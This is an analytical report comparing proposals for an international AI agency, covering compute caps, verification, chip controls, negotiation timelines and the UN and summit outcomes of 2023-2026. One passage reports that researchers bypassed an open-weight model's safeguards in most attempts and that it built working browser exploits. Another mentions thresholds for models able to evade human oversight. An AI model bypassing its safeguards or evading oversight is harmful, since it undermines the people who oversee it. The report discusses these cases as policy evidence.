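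Two early proposals appear in the review of AI institutions that Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos wrote for LawAI. Daniel Dewey proposed a monopoly, and Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed a "global watchdog agency" that could halt unlawful attempts to build AGI.

| Step | Before 2023 | 2023 | 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Wallach and Marchant; Kemp and colleagues | Marcus and Reuel | |
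| Set standards | Erdélyi and Goldsmith; Chesterman | | |
| Audit states | | Ho and colleagues; Trager and colleagues | |
| Inspect firms | | OpenAI | Belfield |
| Forbid projects | Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy | Miotti's treaty | Christoph; *International Agreements on AI Safety*; MIRI |
| Run a monopoly | Dewey | Hausenloy and colleagues | Forethought |

Several of these placements are matters of judgement. Chesterman's red lines would forbid some kinds of AI, but he did not expect firm limits on research at first. OpenAI's agency could restrict a model's deployment, which is close to forbidding a project. Ho and colleagues thought monitoring might be necessary but were not certain, so their organisation could be placed a step lower, or a step higher if it inspected data centres. Belfield's agency might never progress to inspections. Marcus and Reuel mentioned the IAEA as a precedent, but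 the tasks they described were advisory.

The scale measures the international body's power, not how much AI development the rules would prevent. Forethought's project ranks above MIRI's agreement, but it would let members train models a thousand times larger than MIRI's limit without seeking approval. MIRI's agreement would prevent far more development, although its agency would build nothing.

Proposals had already reached the top of the scale before 2023, so later ones did not introduce a more powerful kind of body. The bottom of the scale changed more clearly, because the 2023 designs ranged from advice to a monopoly within about six months, while all the later ones in the table would at least monitor companies. This may be partly because of who was writing. MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, which published Christoph's report, and the Existential Risk Observatory, which employs two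 of the three people who wrote *International Agreements on AI Safety*, are all concerned with catastrophic risks. People who wanted something milder may not have designed an agency at all. LawAI's review notes that many proposals for building political consensus would use existing forums such as the G20.

Miotti's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP was already below the largest training runs of 2023. MIRI chose the same figure in 2025, when the largest runs had grown much larger, so its cap was stricter relative to them. Forethought set a higher threshold, with a temporary monopoly that would begin at 10²⁷ FLOP.

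After 2023, the published designs would on balance forbid more, and several gave fewer states a say in how the agency used its powers. Marcus and Reuel wanted a global agency, and Hausenloy and colleagues wanted every country to be able to join MAGIC. But Forethought's proposal has nine founders, and MIRI's council went from fifteen seats to two. Cihon and colleagues had described roughly this trade-off between broad membership and strict rules in 2020. Christoph's design is an exception, since it would give every country votes.

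### A training run in a member state

Suppose a company in a member state plans a training run at ten times each design's threshold. That run would be 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP under Christoph's rules, 10²⁵ under the four designs with a threshold of 10²⁴, and 10²⁸ under Forethought's. Six of the designs would handle the case as follows.

| Design | Who learns of it | Who decides | How fast | What follows |
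|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The agency, perhaps by tracking compute and energy | The agency | No answer | Audits and limits on deployment; no answer if the company refuses |
| Trager and colleagues | The national regulator, from the developer and the data centre | The national regulator | Before training, with no deadline | A licence or a refusal; a state that ignores breaches could lose its certificate |
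| Hausenloy and colleagues | The cloud company | Nobody, because the ban is automatic | Before training | The cloud company refuses the job; no answer on penalties |
| Miotti's treaty | The national government | The national government | "Swiftly", with no deadline | The government stops the run; no answer on penalties |
| Belfield | The national regulator, whose work the agency monitors | The national regulator | Before training | Approval or refusal; a state that ignores breaches could lose access to chips |
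| MIRI's US–China agreement | The government and the Technical Body | The ban is automatic, but the Technical Body could grant an exemption | Before training; an accused state has five days to explain itself | If the run goes ahead, loss of hardware, sanctions or force |

If the company were American, the outcome would depend mainly on the US government under almost all of these designs. American regulators would decide under Trager and colleagues' scheme and under Belfield's, and the international body would judge only whether they were doing their job. Miotti's treaty makes the government responsible for stopping a company it may regard as a national asset. MAGIC's ban gives American officials less discretion, but they would still have to make cloud companies obey it.

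MIRI's agreement has much stronger penalties, but the United States has a veto, so China would have to accept the run or act alone. MIRI's earlier draft had no veto and could have restrained the United States, and perhaps OpenAI's agency could have too. The designs that could most easily restrain an American company are therefore among the hardest for the United States to accept.

Speed matters most when a company hides its plans. Ten thousand H100s at full speed would complete 10²⁵ FLOP in about twelve days, so almost half the run could be finished within the five days that MIRI allows for an explanation. Miotti's treaty would have governments report suspected projects to the UN Security Council, which has no deadline for acting. Trager and colleagues rejected that route partly because they considered it "highly politicized" and thought AI needed faster responses. A licence or an automatic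 ban avoids the delay if the company or its data centre operator is honest, but otherwise someone has to notice the run while it is under way.

### The same run outside the agreement

If the company were in a state that had not joined, neither it nor its government would have to report the run. Members would have to learn of it from chip sales and intelligence. They also could not simply order the company to stop, because a treaty does not normally bind states outside it.

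Trager and colleagues, Belfield, and Hausenloy and colleagues would all rely on trade restrictions against countries that had not joined or met the standards. The bans would therefore already apply to this country, and each member would enforce its own. None of these designs gives anyone outside the country the power to decide whether the run goes ahead. The body that Trager and colleagues propose might notice the run if it kept a register of chips. A powerful member might also monitor foreign companies itself, as the US aviation regulator assesses other countries' safety oversight, though Trager and colleagues expected this to be controversial.

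Planning the run would therefore bring no new penalty. The bans might keep the country from getting enough chips, but they would do little to stop a company that already had them. Forethought's plan deals with this better because it rewards outside countries that refrain from frontier training, so the company's government would still have something to lose when it made the decision.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would enforce limits through chip licences and registries of chip owners. Chips that needed a licence to run could remain under some control after delivery. According to the paper, the technology for such schemes is not yet ready.

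Miotti's treaty has no article on training in non-member countries. Members could report their suspicions to the Security Council, but the treaty sets no deadline and does not specify what would happen next. OpenAI's agency would presumably have authority over such training too, but OpenAI did not explain how the agency would enter a country that refused it access. Christoph's proposal also relies on the Security Council, where a veto could protect the country.

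Under MIRI's agreement, intelligence agencies would probably find the project. Any member could then decide on a cyberattack or a military strike without waiting for the council, so the response could be very fast.

Members might also respond by leaving the agreement. Finke imagines an outside state that has bought enough chips for a run at the limit and has just begun to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to complete, so Finke recommends that members be free to leave after four months' notice. Miotti's treaty requires six months' notice, and MIRI's agreement requires a year. If a member gave notice on the day construction began, the outside state could have a working data centre two months before the member could leave under Miotti's treaty, and eight months before it could leave under MIRI's agreement.

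Finke's figure assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's growth in computing power. MIRI assumes that they can, by controlling chips and using force if necessary, which makes a longer notice period easier to defend. A short period also makes the agreement easier to abandon for less serious reasons. Four months would be shorter than most notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements that Finke cites.

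Members might still be able to leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to withdraw after certain fundamental changes of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider's chance to overtake the members could be one. That argument looks weak because the rule covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and anyone negotiating a cap on AI would surely foresee that a country outside it might try to catch up.

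### What earlier comparisons found

In a 2023 review for LawAI, Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 proposals for new institutions into seven models by main function: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating policy, enforcing restrictions, responding to emergencies, carrying out joint research or sharing benefits. Proposals to enforce restrictions were particularly common. Their main criticism was that most proposals were vague about the specific features an institution would need.

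Maas and Villalobos do not explain how they searched for proposals, so the 49 are better read as a broad collection than as a representative sample. They deliberately left out plans to extend existing institutions, though they acknowledged that governments increasingly prefer such plans to founding new bodies. Because they sorted proposals by function, one paper can appear under several models, and the ideas of Ho and colleagues appear under five of the seven. The number of proposals for a model is therefore a poor measure of how many people support it.

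In *AI Global Governance*, a draft report for Global Partners Digital and the European Center for Non-profit Law, Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024) instead examined seventeen possible precedents. Sixteen already existed, including the IAEA, ICAO and CERN, and the other was a proposed UN advisory service on human rights. They chose bodies that a UN advisory group had mentioned in its December 2023 interim report or that academic papers had discussed. They assessed each body's effects on human rights and how open it was to outsiders, mostly from public documents and a few interviews.

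They judged the Financial Action Task Force most harshly and would not recommend it as a model for AI. They criticised its lack of transparency and the burden it places on poorer countries. Banks trying to comply with its rules have also denied services to customers they consider risky, including civil society groups. Trager and colleagues used it as a model because governments increasingly follow its recommendations. Both assessments can be right, since pressure strong enough to change a government's laws can also harm people who had no part in making them. An AI body that punished whole countries through trade would risk similar harm.

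Canales and colleagues were also wary of the IAEA, whose task of promoting nuclear energy may conflict with policing it. An AI agency that rewarded members with advanced models while restricting their use would have the same double role. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that nuclear models are especially prominent in proposals for safety standards, monitoring and verification. Canales and colleagues thought ICAO's ability to adapt during the COVID-19 pandemic was worth copying, but warned against its dependence on the United States for a fifth of its funding.

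They recommended that the UN begin with scientific assessment and risk monitoring, then coordinate standards, then widen access to AI, and add enforcement last, once there was more agreement. This resembles the gradual approach Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed in 2018 and is nearly the reverse of the draft treaties, which would start with a ban. The difference follows partly from what each group fears. Gradual development suits harms that regulators can observe and correct, but it offers little protection if the first serious failure is irreversible.

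*International Agreements on AI Safety* has a narrower sample than either of these studies, covering proposals from 2023 onwards that deal with the risks of advanced general-purpose AI and leaving out effects on jobs, inequality and the environment. That focus helps explain why compute thresholds dominate its findings, whereas Canales and colleagues discuss access and participation at length. Maas and Villalobos, like *International Agreements on AI Safety*, compared mostly bodies that do not exist, while Canales and colleagues studied real bodies that, with few exceptions, were not created to govern AI. None of the three could therefore measure how well an international AI agency works.

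## Assumptions the designs share, and how they have held up

No international AI agency exists yet, so its performance can't be measured, but the conditions the designs rely on can be checked. Belfield states some of them, assuming that more compute will keep producing better models and that an agency can concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. Belfield concedes that the proposals would be "much less motivating" if training became far more efficient or developers learned to spread it over many sites. Most other authors leave such conditions unstated. Seven of them recur, and some have held up much better than others.

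### Danger tracks training compute

Any design with a FLOP threshold assumes that training compute roughly predicts how dangerous a model will be. MAGIC depends heavily on this assumption because its ban is defined by a single threshold, 10²⁴ FLOP.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. The estimates that Ho and colleagues cited in 2023 implied that the compute needed falls tenfold every two years, and most newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives its author's best guess as tenfold a year. It puts an 80 per cent chance on a figure between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates about twentyfold a year, while *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates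 of roughly three- to fourfold a year.

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a run at a fixed limit can achieve what took *gᵗ* times as much compute at the start. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, that is a hundredfold after two years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce what takes 10²⁶ today, about the size of the largest runs of 2025. The table shows how far the limit would have to fall to keep blocking the same capability. The last column uses MIRI's assumption that sixteen H100s, the largest cluster its agreement leaves unregistered, run at half their maximum speed.

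| Yearly gain in efficiency | Loosening in two years | Limit needed instead of 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach it on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4× | 2.5 × 10²³ | 183 days |
| 3× | 9× | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 10× | 100× | 10²² | 7.3 days |
| 20× | 400× | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 44 hours |
| 50× | 2,500× | 4 × 10²⁰ | 7 hours |

The middle row shows a problem for MIRI's agreement, which requires no approval or monitoring below 10²² FLOP. Within two years, a developer could reach a capability that the agreement bans today in about a week, without needing approval, on a cluster that no government had to register.

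Thresholds might loosen more slowly than this. Developers made these gains while anyone could do and publish AI research, which MIRI's agreement would restrict. Some techniques also help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which one technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of four at 10²⁵ FLOP. A cap that kept every run small would deny developers much of that benefit. Epoch AI describes a study that accounted for this effect and found that efficiency at 10²³ FLOP grew by a factor of only 2.23 a year, which would loosen a threshold about fivefold in two years. But the study's experiments were at least 100,000 times smaller than the runs it drew conclusions about.

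Better data probably explains much of the rest, including data that larger models produce. In distillation, developers train a small model on a larger one's output. An early example kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute. Distillation helps small models catch up with existing large ones, but it does not let developers surpass the best of them. A cap that left today's models in use would therefore restrain developers at the frontier more effectively than those behind it.

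Training compute is also an unreliable measure of a model's capability. OpenAI used less of it to train GPT-5 than the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on further training of a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A limit on training also leaves people free to run as many copies of a finished model as their chips allow. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times between 2025 and 2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A register that rates clusters by operations per second would miss much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

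The newest difficulty is AI that helps to build AI. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, examined this at one leading company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. If AI doubled the pace of efficiency gains as well, the hundredfold loosening would take one year instead of two.

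One company's results may not hold for the industry, and the acceleration may not continue. Epoch AI has also published an argument that millions of automated researchers could be hard to coordinate, which would limit what they achieve together. But the finding matters especially for MIRI's design, because its drafters accepted that limits on training would not be enough once models could do much of the work of AI research, and that point now seems to be approaching.

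A fixed compute cap on its own is therefore unlikely to work for more than a few years. MIRI proposes making the thresholds adjustable and restricting research, which would keep the cap workable but require far more intrusion. Belfield expected thresholds to rise over time so that they covered only the few largest systems. Rising thresholds can identify the leading developers, but they let systems with any particular dangerous capability fall below the threshold. Trager and colleagues' scheme needs the least change because it would license companies as well as models, and a regulator can question a company about its research whatever the size of its next training run.

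### Only a few developers matter

Belfield focuses on the largest companies because no university or start-up could pay for the largest future training runs. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and Belfield thought a run 10,000 times larger might be possible by 2030. That run would need a data centre with tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

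The number of developers at the frontier has stayed small, as the designs assumed. But some developers just behind the frontier publish their models' weights, so anyone can use them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far these models lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true delay could be longer.

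Other measures give somewhat larger gaps. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions, possibly because developers prepare their models for the public ones. In cybersecurity, Barry puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

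That model is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave it only to trusted defenders. Five months later GLM-5.3 could build such attacks too. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu AI, but a test by Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it did so for six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, by working out the weaknesses from repairs that had not yet reached users.

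If the weights of frontier models are published, an agency could still supervise the few organisations able to train such models, but it could not supervise everyone who uses them or recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Any plan that relies on restricting deployment, one of the powers OpenAI proposed in 2023, would therefore fail unless the agency also decided whether developers may publish weights. Adding that power to its mandate would be simple to draft but harder to pass, since Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated a ban and declined it.

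The draft treaties take opposite approaches to models that already exist. Miotti's text would forbid people to possess models above the cap, which would require governments to search for copies. MIRI's would let people keep any model that existed before the agreement, an exemption that covers more models the longer states wait to sign. It would include GLM-5.3 if states signed today, but would not have when MIRI published the text in November 2025.

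The delay before a capability spreads also has some value. The defenders who received Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software before similar models became public. An agency that learned of a new capability when the first company developed it could use the following months to organise similar work, even if it could not stop the capability from spreading.

### A few states control the chips

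Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement and MIRI's system of registers both depend on a supply of AI chips narrow enough for a few governments to control. Belfield judged in 2024 that chip smuggling was minor and that China was far from self-sufficient.

The judgement about China's own industry has held up so far. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's Ascend chips, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. China is also more exposed than the United States to a disruption in the supply of chips.

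Chip smuggling looks more serious than it did. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, that sum would buy roughly 96,000 H100s, which could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two weeks if they were in one place and running at full speed. The smuggled chips may be of other types, and they may have gone to many buyers. But the figure covers only one route, and an agreement to deny a country chips would have to close such routes to have much effect.

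AI chips become harder to account for as the industry grows. New AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped around 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip designed by Google, with the combined computing power of two million H100s. If one in a thousand of those TPUs went missing, the loss would equal 2,000 H100s, enough for 125 clusters small enough to go unregistered under MIRI's agreement.

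More fundamentally, a shortage of chips has not kept Chinese developers far behind. China has received about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity, yet the open-weight model that was three months behind the frontier in December came from a Chinese company. Smuggled chips, rented computing abroad, distillation and efficient training may all have contributed. Refusing chips to a country is a much more reliable way to limit how many models it can train and run than to limit how good its best model is.

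Both designs would fail if several countries learned to make advanced chips in large numbers, since neither has another way to find training runs or reward compliance. That has not happened, and for now the designs need better tracking and more modest expectations of what a chip ban can achieve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that supply chain bottlenecks are likely to loosen the longer governments wait.

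### Inspectors can check compliance without learning secrets

An inspector who can tell whether a training run is legal may also learn how to repeat it. MIRI's agreement is the design most exposed to this problem, because American and Chinese inspectors would work in each other's data centres. MIRI lists leaks of sensitive information among the agreement's drawbacks.

Inspectors would learn least from counting chips, locating them or checking only whether they are busy. They would learn much more from repeating a sample of the declared computation, but they would need the developer's code and data. Tamper-resistant chips that could report their own use would reduce this conflict between verification and confidentiality, but they are not yet ready. No treaty currently applies any of these methods to AI.

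METR's work at Anthropic is a useful test of more thorough inspection. Anthropic gave the outside researchers deep access but kept the right to remove non-public information from what they published. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on anything Anthropic had removed. But Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the cuts were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

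A company can let outsiders in and still protect its secrets, as long as everyone else is willing to trust the outsiders. That may be enough for a national regulator, but it would be much less convincing to a rival government, particularly because METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Beijing would have to accept an American organisation's reading of documents Beijing could not see, and Washington would have to accept a Chinese organisation's reading on the same terms.

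Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, goes further and calls verification practically impossible. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), a news report on the prospects for an AI counterpart to the IAEA, he cites the secrecy of advanced projects, the number of users and the ease of building AI into other systems. The last two are good reasons to doubt that anyone could track finished software, but they apply much less to a data center with 100,000 chips.

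The assumption that inspectors can check compliance without exposing company secrets depends on what they have to find out. To enforce a limit on the size of training runs, they only need to measure the compute used, which reveals little. As training compute becomes a worse measure of danger, an agency has to ask what a model can do, how its developer trained it and whether it is helping to design the next one, which is the information companies guard most closely. Trager and colleagues would leave such questions to national regulators. This protects the secrets, and it undermines the design only if governments cannot be trusted to police their own companies.

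Inspections may also put less at risk than companies suppose, because a government with good hackers might be able to learn a competitor's methods without an inspector. Belfield pointed out in 2024 that no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level likely to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees.

### Civilian and military AI can be separated

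The organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed would have no authority over systems that a state builds for its armed forces. This works only if the dangerous projects are mostly civilian and officials can tell civilian projects from military ones.

The first condition still seems to hold, since private companies developed all the leading models described above. The second has become harder to defend. Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 are commercial products, yet they can do work that armies and intelligence services want done. The purpose of a task can also be unclear, because a defender looking for weaknesses in a browser starts the same way as an attacker. Kozyulin makes the same point about dual use, and adds that the Pentagon's position will matter a great deal. Evidence about military projects is scarce because governments keep them secret.

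The overlap does less damage to certification than it might seem, because a company's regulator can apply the civilian rules when the company trains a model, whoever buys it later. The exemption becomes dangerous when a government trains frontier models itself or takes over a company that does. An amendment could cover that case by applying the rules to all training runs above a certain size, regardless of the owner.

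MIRI's draft takes roughly that approach. It would require military clusters to be registered along with the rest, but allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. This replaces the technical assumption that the two kinds of AI can be separated with the political assumption that militaries will admit foreign inspectors.

### The United States and China would join, or others could compel them

All the stronger designs depend on at least one of these two countries. Belfield's agreement needs American chips, Forethought's coalition needs American membership, and MIRI's council consists of both governments. Trager and colleagues hoped that losing markets would lead countries that stayed out to join.

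*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes a good case that the United States and China together could bring in almost every other country. They could offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose sanctions if those offers failed. The two countries have received more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing capacity, so few others could build frontier models against their wishes.

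The rest of the world has little power to pressure either the United States or China. By the same figures, all other countries together have received about 18 per cent of the capacity, a quarter of the American share. Some have strong leverage, such as the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make chipmaking equipment, but withholding it from the United States would also cut off their own supply of chips and invite retaliation. Governments have already used much of that leverage against China. Banning either country's models from foreign markets would work poorly, because businesses elsewhere want the American models and can download the Chinese ones.

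MIRI's drafters acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their agreement, which is a great deal to ask of a government that rejects global regulation. They also acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist, and offer a text that governments could adopt quickly if it did. That possibility is a reason to prepare, but it does not show that either government will change its mind.

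If both countries refuse, MIRI's agreement fails, and changing its voting rules or thresholds would not save it. An American refusal would also end Forethought's plan and leave Belfield's with few chips to withhold. Trager and colleagues' organisation could start without either country, as they proposed, and still help its members write rules and train regulators, but most of those members would be countries that do not build frontier AI.

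### There is time to negotiate

A treaty takes years to write and ratify, so any design that relies on one assumes that the danger will not arrive before the treaty is in force. Belfield expected the new institutions to take "years or decades", and Christoph's plan would not fully enforce its moratorium until the fifth year.

Both of the usual precedents were slow to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA came into existence in July 1957. Diplomats spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention before it opened for signature in January 1993. It took effect in April 1997, when the organisation that carries out its inspections began work.

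METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model can complete it in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks. It rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. At that rate, it would double twelve times, or grow about 4,000-fold, in the time it took to create the IAEA, and fourteen times in the time between the signing of the chemical weapons treaty and the first day of its inspectorate.

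Trends like this can slow, and success at software tasks is not a direct measure of danger. Mozilla fitted earlier METR data and estimated a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. Even at that rate, the time horizon would double about eight times, growing roughly 250-fold, while states set up an agency at the IAEA's speed. Negotiators who set a numerical limit at the start of such talks would be regulating much more capable models by the end.

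Some forecasters think that far less time remains. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* after METR published its findings on Anthropic, all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. By their definition, this happens when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that simply extrapolating the acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. Epoch AI's February article predicted that shortages of computing power would prevent such an explosion, but it was published nine months before METR's report.

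An agency proposed today would open in the summer of 2030 if it took as long to set up as the IAEA did. If Lifland and colleagues are right, that would be about three years too late for the change it was meant to supervise. Plans that introduce binding powers only after a long series of steps, as Belfield's and Christoph's do, would then fail whatever their other merits. A body that only gave advice or wrote standards could start sooner and would lose less by being late.

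Belfield answers that progress can be gradual and that governments have already taken the first steps. MIRI's drafters would rather have a complete text ready for leaders to adopt quickly. Their staged version would begin with steps that need no treaty, but it leaves binding limits until last, and the forecasters expect the most important developments very soon.

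## What governments adopted, 2023 to 2026

While researchers were designing agencies with inspectors and licences, governments negotiated texts that are nearly all soft law. None gives an international body the right to enter a laboratory or data centre. Governments also created a UN scientific panel, linked their national testing institutes and, in July 2026, signed an agreement to found an AI organisation in Shanghai. Two months later, the leaders of twenty countries asked UN members to consider something closer to the agencies researchers had proposed.

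### The UN's advisers and the question of an agency

Guterres appointed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023, three months after promising the Security Council to convene one. Its 39 members came from governments, universities, companies and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. Carme Artigas, a Spanish official, and James Manyika, an executive at Google, co-chaired it. The body's mandate was to analyse the international governance of AI and recommend options, so its recommendations could not bind states.

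In an interim report that December, the members listed seven functions that international institutions might perform, roughly from easiest to hardest. Regular scientific assessment came first, and common standards came a little later. Monitoring risks and coordinating emergency responses came sixth, and holding countries and companies to agreed norms came seventh.

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its members had considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one for the time being. They wrote that states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. They did not specify what evidence would show that this had happened, or who would judge it. Governments that want an agency and governments that want to wait can therefore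 both cite the report.

They recommended seven lighter measures instead:

- a scientific panel
- a policy dialogue twice a year
- an exchange for technical standards
- a network for training officials and researchers
- a fund for countries short of computing power and skills
- a framework for sharing data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

Most of these deal with unequal access more than with dangerous models. The members had reviewed seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none, so being left out was the more immediate problem for most UN countries.

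### A panel and a yearly dialogue

UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, a few days after the final report appeared. The compact is an annex to a broader resolution, the Pact for the Future, and is not a treaty. In its AI section, states committed to creating the panel and the dialogue, the first two items on the advisers' list.

Governments took another eleven months to agree on the details. Resolution 79/325, which the General Assembly adopted on 26 August 2025, gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI forty members. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in a report that must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and other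 interested groups together once a year, though the UN's advisers had wanted it to meet twice a year. Its co-chairs write a summary of the discussion. The panel and the dialogue deal only with non-military AI.

Neither the panel nor the dialogue has any power over a developer or a state. The panel cannot demand information from companies, test models or recommend rules, and the dialogue cannot adopt binding decisions. In 2019 Kemp and colleagues asked the UN for a panel, a coordinator and a research organisation. Six years later the UN had created only the panel, with the dialogue in place of the coordinator.

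The United States opposed even this. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the forty experts, with the United States and Paraguay against. At the G7 in 2019, the American government had also vetoed a panel that could only write reports.

The dialogue held its first session in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, argues that the UN's initiatives cannot produce binding regulation and notes that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty on AI. This fairly describes the mandates. A panel's work can still help lead to a treaty, as the climate panel's did, but states would have to decide separately to negotiate one.

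### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

A separate series of meetings began outside the UN at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They agreed to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them, and develop national policies that might differ. They also agreed to support a research network on frontier AI safety. Miotti had proposed a global compute cap in a plan written for the summit, but the declaration contains no cap and no plan for an agency.

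The governments came closest to a trigger at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless mitigated. They had in mind models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight. They planned to develop proposals for the following summit, in France. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not join this statement.

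Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to set risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each company would choose its own thresholds and judge whether a model had crossed them. OpenAI, one of the sixteen, had proposed in 2023 to give an international authority power over such models.

The governments' work on thresholds did not lead to an agreement. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. It covers access, jobs, energy use and trust, but sets no thresholds for severe risk. The United States and Britain did not sign. Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

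The New Delhi summit in February 2026 attracted the most support, with 88 countries and international organisations endorsing its declaration, including the United States, China and Britain. The declaration set out voluntary projects, including a charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of tools and tests for making systems trustworthy. It also required the least of governments, which could endorse it without changing a law or sharing any information about a model.

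The hosts wanted many governments to sign, so these texts are good evidence of what a large group would sign together but poor evidence of what any one government would have accepted in a smaller group.

### A network of testing institutes

The summits left behind AI safety institutes, permanent public bodies that test advanced models and study how to make them safe. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. In Seoul, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their work, and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

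The members compare methods and run tests together. In an early exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, to see how much differences in method changed the results. This is useful groundwork for any agency, which would need tests that different countries trust. But anyone can download Llama 3.1, so the exercise showed little about whether a company would give a foreign institute access to an unreleased model. Better evidence comes from late 2024, when the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The companies had agreed to this voluntarily.

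Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China set up its own counterpart in 2025 but does not belong to the network.

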